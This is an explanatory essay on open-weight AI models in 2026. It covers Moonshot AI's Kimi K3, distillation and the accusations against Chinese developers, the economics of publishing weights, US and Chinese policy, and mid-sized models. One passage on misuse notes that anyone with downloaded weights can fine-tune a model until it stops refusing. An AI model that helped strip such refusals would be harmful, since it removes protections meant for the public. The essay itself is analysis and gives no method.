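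Moonshot AI's rivals can use all of this too. In his Interconnects essay on Moonshot AI's K3, Lambert notes that Alibaba's Qwen models and Olmo Hybrid, from the American non-profit Ai2, have moved to related designs. OpenAI and Anthropic can read the same papers, and if a technique helps them as much as it helps Moonshot AI, their advantage in compute stays the same.

Moonshot AI attributes K3's reported 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over K2 to Kimi Delta Attention, a change that lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers, a sparser mixture of experts, and better training and data recipes. The company doesn't break the gain down, so outsiders can't tell how much the new attention contributed. K3 came out a year after K2, and common estimates of shared algorithmic progress run from 2 to 6 times a year. The measures may not be quite comparable, but a 2.5-fold gain doesn't suggest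 that Moonshot AI is improving its methods faster than everyone else.

### How distillation works

A developer can also learn from a rival's model without knowing how the rival made it. In distillation, one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). The original method, from 2015, trains the student to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all those probabilities, so most distillation from them now works with the teacher's written answers instead, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. A typical project goes like this:

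1. The developer writes or collects thousands of prompts that call for the ability it wants, such as fixing a bug.
2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if it can get it.
3. It checks the answers and throws out the bad ones.
4. It fine-tunes the student to predict each token of the remaining answers.
5. It tests the student, and often continues with reinforcement learning.

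AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation that drew on more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an early example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by others.

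Early attempts were disappointing. In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged their output about as good as ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed hardly any improvement on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover well. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident style but little of its knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should work on better base models.

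Distillation has worked much better for reasoning, probably because the student sees every step of a solution and the developer can check whether the final answer is right. DeepSeek used its R1 model as a teacher for several Qwen models, with these results (in per cent), which Epoch AI reports:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (school competition maths) | GPQA (hard science questions) |
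|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The students kept nearly all of R1's score on the easier maths test but lost a good deal on science questions, which depend more on knowledge. A developer could train such a student with about 4 billion tokens of R1's output. Epoch AI doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

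### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The counts and purposes in the table come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The token estimates assume 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, as Lambert does.

| Developer | Exchanges | Approximate tokens | Main targets |
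|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Use of tools, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | Coding and use of tools |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

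By July, Anthropic had extended its accusations to Z.ai and Alibaba, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). That month, the White House's science adviser accused Moonshot AI of large-scale distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether K3 had learned from OpenAI's models, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* reported. OpenAI made the accusation itself on 30 September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

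China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

There is much less evidence on how much distillation helped the companies than on whether they did it. US agencies accused six Chinese companies on 8 September, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic quantified distillation's contribution. Anthropic says only that the Chinese developers' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese developers had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the developers' work said it was one of several factors, including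 engineering, algorithms and data.

The amounts for Moonshot AI and MiniMax are too large to dismiss. Lambert compares them with the 20 billion tokens that Ai2 used to fine-tune Olmo 3. But he thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. Even a large collection may not help, since a teacher model's answers sometimes make the student model worse, and nobody can reliably predict when.

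Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed by a factor of several, but not ten. In the earlier example, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute was 11 months behind. If distillation cut the compute it needed to a third, it would be less than six months behind. On these assumptions, distillation shortens the lag by about five months, which is a lot when the whole lag is three or four months. But the threefold saving is a guess from thin evidence, and some of that evidence comes from models such as Olmo 3 that also differed from their competitors in other ways.

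Several people who follow the technical work think the effect is smaller. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that a stronger model's output is excellent for starting a student model on reasoning, but that losing access to it wouldn't hamper Chinese developers much. Lambert, who has built open models, wrote after K3's release that distillation had contributed to "a relatively small degree" at most. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects that a cut-off would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies without other sources of data. Anthropic and the US government have reasons to emphasise distillation, since they want tighter controls on China, but Lambert also has a stake in the reputation of open models.

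Developers who lose access to Claude or GPT can increasingly use open-weight models as teachers. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* suggests that these may even be easier to learn from, because researchers can modify them. American companies already do this. Thinking Machines, a start-up in San Francisco, used data from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. It couldn't freely have done the same with GPT or Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the training of competing models on their models' outputs.

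### Why following is cheaper, and why it rarely leads to overtaking

Besides using distillation, a follower can save effort by adopting ideas that the leader has already found to work. The leader has to test many ideas to find these, because most fail.

Suppose the leader tries ten ideas at $100 million each before one works, then spends another $100 million on the final training run, for a total of $1.1 billion. A follower that can see which idea worked might need only two attempts to get it right. Including its own final run, the follower would spend $300 million, or 27% of what the leader spent. But once it has caught up, it has no proven idea left to follow, and its next advance will also cost $1.1 billion.

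Real followers seem to save less than this, since Z.ai and MiniMax still used most of their research compute on things other than final training runs. DeepSeek-R1 looks more impressive, since by Epoch AI's very rough estimate it took about a tenth of o1's training compute.

Once a new model is out, a follower also needs time to work out what is new about it and train its own. The training alone might take three months. But K3.1 Pro came out only 64 days after the closed model it matched, so Moonshot AI had probably started the extra training before that model was public. The company may still have learned from earlier Claude models, but it can't have simply copied the latest one.

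To get ahead, a follower needs better methods of its own. Developers short of compute have strong reasons to look for them, and DeepSeek has found some important ones, including the attention design that K3 uses. A company planning a very large training run may also be reluctant to risk an untried method on it. Even so, Epoch AI expects the richest companies to innovate at least as fast as followers do, because testing new algorithms takes a lot of compute. Between them, Google and OpenAI developed the transformer, scaling laws for language models and the first reasoning models.

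In March 2026 Lambert wrote in Interconnects that open models could win outright only if progress stalled or if their developers made a scientific breakthrough that stayed hidden from the leading laboratories. Hiding a breakthrough is hard for a company that publishes its weights and a 47-page technical report. Closed rivals with more processors could use the idea in their next model and wouldn't have to publish their improvements.

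A distilled model can sometimes overtake the model it learned from, though. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, which Lambert attributes largely to distillation from internal versions of Opus. Good data and quick iteration made up for the smaller size. After K3, he wrote that people should take more seriously the possibility of a Chinese developer leading outright, but he still expected the best models to come from American companies.

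### What is harder to copy

Lambert argued in March 2026 that the gap between open-weight models and the frontier was growing because the most valuable know-how was moving out of rivals' reach. A developer could once train its own model on the complete answers of a rival's chatbot. A modern coding agent also depends on training environments that customers never see, each combining a task, a simulated computer to work on and a way of grading the result.

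Reinforcement learning also limits how much a developer can borrow from other models, because the model has to learn from its own attempts. Producing those attempts takes most of the compute.

But environments have turned out easier to build than this suggests. Developers can make coding tasks from public software projects, and Moonshot AI has given away the software that runs its simulated computers. Anthropic says the distillers also used Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. If so, followers can get at least some tasks from a rival's model, although they still have to pay for the training.

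Records of real use may be a more durable advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI can see where people correct or abandon their coding agents, and could use that feedback directly in training. By mid-2026, Lambert was describing this in Interconnects as the first clear technical area where closed laboratories could dominate. Moonshot AI has users too, and it bases some of its internal tests on problems from their work. But it doesn't see what happens when a company runs K3 on its own machines, so it loses some feedback by publishing the weights.

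Lambert also expected closed models to pull ahead in law and medicine, where a developer may have to pay professionals or negotiate with institutions to get data. Interconnected argues that data in general is less of a problem, because supplying it is a business with low barriers to entry and Chinese companies will meet the demand. It also considers ByteDance's video data and Xiaomi's data from devices at least as good as Google's or Apple's, but neither would help much with an American court filing.

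Users also depend on more than the weights. An agent includes the tools a model can use, such as a search engine, and a harness, the program that passes information between the model, the tools and the user. Anthropic designs Claude and its coding product, Claude Code, to work together, while an open-weight model has to work in whatever software its users choose. K3, for example, relies on its own earlier reasoning, and Moonshot AI warns that its quality may become highly unstable if a harness doesn't send all of that reasoning back or a user switches to K3 mid-session. Moonshot AI recommends its own Kimi Code and admits that K3 still has "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with the best closed models.

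K3 led Lambert to estimate that open models were three to five months behind, rather than the six to nine he had previously thought. He wrote that Moonshot AI was solving many of the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic with far less money, and that Chinese companies had shown they could do more than follow quickly. He still thought American companies would probably stay ahead, but mainly because they could raise more capital and had growing profits to reinvest. Shortly before K3, he had already described the long-term contest as more about economics than ability.

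## Why a developer would give a frontier model away

A developer that publishes its weights creates competition for itself, because any company with enough processors can run the model and sell access to it without having paid for the training. Lambert wrote in Interconnects in March 2026 that very few businesses have a real monetary reason to publish their weights, and that most of those releasing open models were acting out of hope, principle or generosity. If that is right, open-weight models could fall behind even though several companies can afford to build good ones.

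Whether publishing pays depends on three quantities. Let R be the revenue a model would earn if its developer kept it closed, s the share of that revenue the developer would keep after publishing, and G the value of everything else it would gain by publishing. The developer comes out ahead if

G > (1 − s) × R

Suppose a closed model would earn $1 billion a year, and the developer would keep 60% of that after publishing the weights because many customers prefer to buy from the company that made the model. Publishing then costs $400 million a year, which is worthwhile if the other benefits are worth $500 million. If the next model could earn $3 billion, publishing would cost $1.2 billion and the same benefits would no longer be enough. So the case for publishing tends to weaken as a developer's models get better and start to sell, unless the other benefits grow too.

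The formula leaves out the cost of training because the developer has already paid it when deciding whether to publish the model. Training costs still matter for the next model, because a company can have a good reason to publish its current model but be unable to pay for another.

### What developers get in return

People usually explain Meta's Llama models as an attempt to make a complement cheap. A complement is something customers use together with the product a company makes its money from. Meta makes its money from advertising in its apps, and a free language model would stop rivals from charging it heavily for a technology those apps need. Google had done something similar with its Android operating system and Chrome browser. The investor Bill Gurley, whom Lambert quotes, wrote in 2011 that Google wanted any layer of software between it and its users to be free, to protect its profits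 from search.

Android was expensive to write, but each extra copy cost Google almost nothing. A language model goes out of date within months, and Lambert doubts that giving models away still works as a strategy when taking part properly costs billions of dollars. Meta also gets much of the benefit of open models without releasing its own, as long as Moonshot AI and others keep giving good ones away.

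Nvidia is the only company that Lambert credited with one great reason to be open. Everyone who runs an open model needs processors, and Nvidia sells them. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October. Nvidia's motive should last, because it gains more as more people use open models. But Nvidia only needs models that people want to run, and those don't have to be the best in the world. Neither Beam nor Nvidia's own Nemotron 3 Ultra came close to Kimi K3.1 Pro in Amazon's tests.

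Amazon says it published Ergo because customers want to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. It doesn't mention cloud sales, but it can earn money whenever a customer rents its servers to run an open model, even another developer's. It also earns money from closed models, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent its data centres, so its business doesn't depend on open models outcompeting closed ones.

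Chinese start-ups had a more practical reason. In his essay on Moonshot AI's K3, Lambert writes that they needed to publish their weights to get adoption, attention and feedback, especially from developers around San Francisco. An American company can run published weights on American machines, without sending its data to China. PBS reported that Anysphere, the San Francisco start-up behind the coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged building a product on one of Moonshot's open models. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. Mozilla notes that these figures cover only OpenRouter traffic.

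These companies also keep a fair share of their sales after publishing their models. Moonshot and Z.ai sell coding subscriptions, and Lambert reports very high demand for these even though the models are free to download. Most people would rather pay for a cheap service that works than set up a trillion-parameter model themselves.

But publicity is worth less to a company that is already well known. Lambert thinks the Chinese laboratories' real strategy, much like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, is to build the best models they can. If so, they could stop publishing their models once they no longer need the publicity.

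The Chinese state has its own reasons to want open models. In July 2026, the same week K3 came out, Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Lambert took the speech as a direct commitment to open-source AI and its spread around the world, and knew of no earlier public comment on the subject by a senior Chinese leader. The position may have been less new than Lambert thought, since Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says that Xi "again" emphasised open source and AI as a public good. Xi also presented a new international AI organisation aimed at poorer countries, based in Shanghai and with 29 founding signatories.

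Lambert thinks Chinese officials want wide adoption first and profits later, as they did with cars and solar panels. A state can support this for longer than a start-up's investors can, but it can also change its policy. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told an Asia Society delegation that the government wasn't pressing them to close their models, but Asia Society suspects that the consensus in favour of open weights is less durable than the laboratories believe.

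Research and public service are the most lasting motives. The non-profit Ai2 builds its Olmo models for researchers to study. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, cites the Swiss national model and speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, as models their makers could never have rented. In the formula, R is close to zero for these projects, so publishing costs them almost nothing.

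They are also the developers least able to afford a frontier training run. That could change if governments put in much more money. Lambert predicted in Interconnects in mid-2026 that new ways of funding open models would appear, and that governments would take more interest in these models once they realised that very powerful AI might otherwise belong to one or a few companies. South Korea's sovereign AI programme is an early example, but no public programme has yet paid for anything on the scale of K3.

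### Meta and Alibaba change course

The table lists the main releases and promises by Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

| Date | Developer | Model | What happened to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | Published |
| April 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark | Kept closed |
| July 2026 | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | Promised on 16 July for 27 July, then published |
| July 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 | Promised |
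| August 2026 | Meta | Glimmer | Published under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Autumn 2026 | Meta | Muse Wonder | Kept closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark Open | Published under Meta's own licence |
| 4 November 2026 | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Published |

Meta went from publishing its best model to publishing none of its new ones, and then to publishing one that is less advanced than its best. Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2 (PyTorch, 2026, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*). By the time Meta published it, the company had launched the more advanced Muse Wonder, which it is keeping closed. Meta's Alexandr Wang said that the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

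Meta also attached more conditions to the bigger model. Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, carries a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the model's licence as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use it for free, so presumably some developers cannot.

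Kitson also suggests a legal motive, which is that the EU's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation requirements. This gives developers little reason to publish a frontier model, since the exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risks. Models whose licences limit commercial use may not qualify either.

Alibaba, by contrast, became more open. It had published many smaller Qwen models but sold its largest ones only through its cloud business. Then, on the weekend after K3's launch, it announced that it would release a Qwen 3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters as open weights.

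The timing suggests that K3 influenced the decision. Once a rival offers a better model for anyone to download, a closed model earns less, so its owner gives up less by publishing it. One strong open developer can therefore lead others to publish too. This could reverse if Moonshot stopped publishing and Alibaba could again charge more for a closed flagship.

A promise to release weights is also worth less than an actual release. Mozilla's September ranking has a separate category for models whose weights the developer has "promised, not shipped". Moonshot kept its promise for K3. Alibaba's announcement was a change of policy, but it is too early to count Qwen 3.8 as an open model at the frontier, because Amazon's December comparison of Ergo with seven other leading open-weight models includes no Qwen model.

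The richest companies have mostly published models below their best, or below the frontier. Meta holds Muse Wonder back, and Ergo arrived almost six months behind the closed models it matched. Moonshot, whose income is much less secure, publishes its flagship, and has now twice released models two or three months behind the frontier. The premise that nobody able to build a frontier model has a reason to publish it is therefore too strong. It is much less certain that the reason will last, and for companies like Moonshot that depends on money.

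### Who pays for the next model

Open-weight developers have started to charge more. Moonshot priced K3 at about $12 per million tokens, closer to the price of Anthropic's mid-range models than to the deeply discounted prices of its earlier releases, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). On 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Mozilla calls this the first time the list price of an open model has risen.

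A company may raise prices because it is short of money or because it has more customers than it can serve. The second reason seems to apply to Moonshot, at least in part, since it had to turn away new subscribers after K3's launch.

Developing K3 probably took between $100 million and $700 million of computing, based on the multipliers that Denain and Wu found at other companies. If Moonshot received an average of $12 per million tokens and spent half of that on running the model, it would have to sell roughly 17 to 117 trillion tokens to recover the cost. For comparison, it trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. The real sales figure may well be higher, because Moonshot also has to pay for salaries and data, and companies usually charge less for the tokens a customer sends in. Tokens that other companies sell from their own copies of K3 earn Moonshot nothing unless the licence requires those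 companies to pay.

Investors can cover the difference for a while. Z.ai and MiniMax raised money on the stock market in January 2026, and a headline linked in ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports Moonshot considering a listing of its own in July. But they have to believe that an open developer will eventually earn a good return on models its competitors can also sell.

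Lambert had forecast that Chinese laboratories would have trouble with funding, possibly before the end of 2026. In early December they showed little outward sign of it. Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro a month earlier, and it was closer to the closed models than K3 had been.

That doesn't refute the forecast. Lambert gave only an earliest date, and he didn't expect the models to suffer until some months after the money ran short. Private companies can also run short of money well before outsiders notice. For now the forecast is unconfirmed, and a shortage of processors looks like a more immediate problem for Moonshot than a lack of customers.

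### Reasons to hold back

Some developers also keep their weights private because they worry about misuse. The developer of a closed model can filter requests, look for suspicious patterns and ban accounts, but can't do any of this when someone runs a downloaded copy on their own hardware. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune it until it stops refusing.

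Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because of the particular risks of open weights, and reports strong safeguards across the categories it measured. Those results are for the model as released, so they don't guarantee how it will behave after someone deliberately alters it.

A release is also permanent. If users discover a dangerous ability in a closed model, its owner can restrict the model the same day. An open developer can take down its download page, but it can't delete the copies on other people's machines. Waiting too long is easier to correct, because the developer can still publish later and will have lost only some users and time.

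Lambert thinks an open release of Claude Mythos in July 2026 would have done relatively little harm. (By October he was publicly asking whether he had been wrong about cyber risks.) But he doesn't want open models to lead. He thinks it is much safer for the strongest models to be available only under their owners' control for several months before open ones match them, because an open model alone at the frontier would give everyone abilities that nobody had had time to study or prepare for.

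This makes a lag useful to open developers. A company that publishes a model three months behind the frontier can point out that the world has already lived with something similar. If an open developer took the lead, it would lose that argument, and the safety case against publishing would be at its strongest.

The usual reply is that capable open models will come from somewhere anyway. Lambert argues that training a model near the frontier costs little compared with using AI on a large scale, so if the United States banned open models above a certain amount of training compute, another state would eventually train and release one, and it would reach Americans with less oversight. He also worries that American companies defending their systems could be limited to closed models that refuse many security tasks, while foreign attackers could still use good Chinese models to look for weaknesses.

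The strength of this reply depends on whether one developer holds back or all of them do. Suppose five developers could each publish a model with some dangerous ability, and each independently has a 30% chance of doing so within a year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. If one developer decides not to publish, that chance falls only to 76%, so its restraint achieves little. If a rule that binds all five cuts each developer's chance to 10%, the chance that at least one publishes falls to 41%.

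Dozens of organisations can train a model that would have led the field in 2024, and nobody can realistically stop all of them from publishing one. Far fewer can train a model that is three months behind today's frontier, and Alibaba's announcement after K3 suggests that these developers influence each other. Even if publication is inevitable, a delay gives defenders time to prepare.

### What Washington and Beijing did

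American officials had been considering restrictions on Chinese models for some time when K3 came out. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four plans from 2025:

- putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have cut off American access to their models without a licence
- an official warning about the threat from these laboratories
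- an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- rules against Chinese open models under the government's powers to protect supply chains

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. An interagency panel later approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, Stan reported in June (*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026).

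K3 revived the idea in July. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites a New York Times report that the White House chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries spent weeks debating how far to go. The options included sanctions, a blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models.

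Companies on both sides of the lobbying had money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic, which were losing business to cheaper Chinese models, pressed for restrictions on national security grounds. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that restrictions would lock in the two companies' lead, and argued that open models help innovation and cyber defence. A group of 179 start-ups wrote to the administration that cutting off foreign models would be a "tax on intelligence", according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*.

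The administration backed off. In early August the White House settled on a framework that lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework excludes open models and explicitly places no restrictions on them once they are public. By mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou.

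It did restrict its own use of them. In October the Department of Homeland Security made public an order that most civilian agencies remove DeepSeek's products and anything developed using them, as Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) summarises. The order dates from late July, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. Two broader proposals were before Congress in mid-October:

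- The China FIREWALL Act would stop the federal government from using or buying Chinese AI models, or software built on them.
- A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. It also covers models that others have substantially derived from them, for instance by fine-tuning or distillation.

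Private American companies can still download K3, but one that hopes to sell software to the government now has a reason to build on something else, and its commercial customers may also question its use of K3. That reduces what Moonshot gains abroad by publishing the model, and gives American developers of open models, such as Reflection AI, a protected market.

Tom's Hardware points out that a total ban could be nearly impossible to enforce because the weights can be downloaded. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) instead proposes requiring every model, open or closed and from any country, to pass tests for risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons before it can enter the American market. Such a rule could bind cloud providers and large companies but would do little about someone who already has a copy.

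While Xi was praising open source, China's government was considering its own limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed. Officials had been discussing these limits with companies including Alibaba and Z.ai since June. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026).

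On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The proposal would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers and simplify licensing for exports of open-source technology, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would also exempt access through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

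The draft is fairly lenient towards open models, but in one respect it would restrict them more than closed services. Moonshot could let foreigners use a new model through its website without falling under the controls. If the model contained restricted technology that wasn't yet public, publishing the weights might require a licence, even if only a simplified one. The government could then stop a release before it became permanent.

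Exporters had to start registering certain technology transfers on the day of the announcement, and the public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights between those dates, so the proposal didn't immediately end releases near the frontier.

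## The case for specialising in mid-sized models

Open developers don't have to chase the frontier. Some people think they would achieve more by building smaller models for narrow kinds of work and leaving the hardest problems to OpenAI and Anthropic. The argument has five steps:

1. Much of the work that companies pay AI models to do is repetitive.
2. A mid-sized model, perhaps with some fine-tuning, is good enough for that work.
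3. It is also far cheaper to run than a frontier model.
4. Open weights have advantages here that closed models can't match, such as keeping data in-house.
5. Open developers should therefore concentrate on mid-sized models.

The fifth claim does not follow from the first four, because a model can be very useful to the people who download it and still earn its developer nothing.

### Small models inside larger agents

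Lambert made a version of this argument in Interconnects in March 2026, dividing future models into three classes. Closed frontier models do the most demanding office work and coding. Large open-weight models compete for the same work and are good enough for much of it. Small open models do narrow, repetitive jobs, often as tools for a closed agent.

He expects the most successful open models to come from the third class, and wants them to be "almost brain-numbingly boring and specific". A frontier agent that does a task hundreds of times could hand it to a small model. For example, a model on the user's own machine could read private files and pass only a summary to Claude. One model could cover many such jobs with adapters, small sets of extra weights that a company trains for each skill and swaps in as needed.

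Hardly anyone builds models like this. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) writes that several companies building agents had asked him for such models, and that most of today's models for fields such as biology aren't specialised enough. He also concedes, based on his conversations with companies that try to build on open models, that closed models are still better at most things.

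*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by researchers at Nvidia, explains why small models might suit agents in particular. An agent splits a job into many separate requests to a language model, such as choosing a tool, filling in the tool's settings or summarising a page. Long prompts restrict the model to one narrow task, so most of a general-purpose model's abilities go unused. A program usually reads the answer, so the format must be exact, and a small model trained on only one format is less likely to use another. Each request also leaves a record that the company running the agent can use as training data. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough to fine-tune a small replacement.

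The Nvidia researchers estimated what share of requests specialised small models could take over in three open-source agents: 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates the staff of a software company; 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows; and 70% in Cradle, which operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen. They based these estimates on what each agent does and didn't test them by swapping in small models.

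The share of requests that a small model handles could also overstate the saving. Suppose the small model costs a twentieth as much per token and handles 60% of requests. The bill falls by 57% if those requests made up 60% of it, but by only 28.5% if they were mostly short and easy and made up 30%.

The Nvidia researchers argue that a company can make a small model reliable enough for a given task by fine-tuning it on that task or letting it reason for longer, even if a larger model of the same generation would do the task better. Smaller models still have less general ability. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on a single processor scores 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on one server scores 10 points below. The researchers' argument therefore holds only for narrow tasks.

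Both versions are also mostly about models at or below the bottom of the 7-to-70-billion-parameter range. The Nvidia paper counts most models under 10 billion parameters as small, and Lambert's example of how good small models have become is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### What fits on which machine

A model's memory needs largely determine where it can run:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

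Storing each parameter in four bits instead of 16 cuts a model's memory use to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality. A billion parameters then take up half a gigabyte. The table assumes four bits, except for Amazon's Ergo, which needs 626 GB. The hardware listed for the models with 1.5, 30 and 106 billion parameters is from AI World's *The new engines of Open Source AI* (2026), part of a research programme that Nvidia supports.

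| Model | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.75 GB | An entry-level laptop with 8 GB |
| 7 billion | 3.5 GB | An ordinary laptop or gaming graphics card |
| 30 billion | 15 GB | A laptop with 64 GB |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | One data-centre processor with 80 GB |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 106 billion | 53 GB | A desk-side workstation |
| Amazon's Ergo | 626 GB | At least eight processors with 80 GB |
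| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | At least 18 processors with 80 GB |

The machine also needs memory for the text it is processing. Loading Ergo onto eight 80 GB processors would leave only 14 GB free, so in practice running the model takes more processors or ones with more memory.

A model's speed depends on its active parameters, not its total. To write a token for a single user, the machine has to read every active weight from memory. If it reads 400 GB per second, a dense model with 70 billion parameters can write at most 11 tokens per second, and one with 7 billion about 114. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. It needs 17.5 GB of memory, like any other mid-sized model with 35 billion parameters, but could write up to about 270 tokens per second, which is faster than the dense 7-billion model.

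That combination has been popular. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely people use open models, calls the model the clearest breakout of the Qwen3.5 family. It had 2.1 million downloads after two weeks, 12 times the number needed to rank in the top ten of its size class.

The upper limit of "mid-sized" is also blurred. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, reports that Meta's Muse Spark Open runs on two Mac Studios, which are desktop computers. At four bits per parameter, its 816 billion parameters take up 408 GB, or 204 GB per machine. If a mid-sized model is defined as one that can run in an office, the limit will have to keep rising.

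### Which sizes people use

If companies wanted mid-sized models for repetitive work, their traffic ought to show it. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter up to November 2025. It found that, among open models, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share of traffic, while mid-sized models, with 15 to 70 billion, and larger ones were gaining it. The mid-sized group had been negligible until November 2024, when Alibaba released Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, a model for programming. This is good evidence that people will use a specialised mid-sized model if somebody makes one.

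Much of the later growth went to much larger models. Lambert and Brand report that in January 2026, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, accounted for 27% of the open-model tokens in OpenRouter's monthly top ten, and DeepSeek's large models for 31%. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that by July the five most used models of any kind came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of these companies concentrate on large models.

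The use of open models on OpenRouter doesn't fit the argument very well either. About 52% of the tokens went on roleplay, which includes storytelling, games and chatting with fictional characters. Programming accounted for 15% to 20%. Routine business tasks, which are central to the first premise, made up a much smaller share. OpenRouter gets these labels by automatically classifying 0.25% of prompts.

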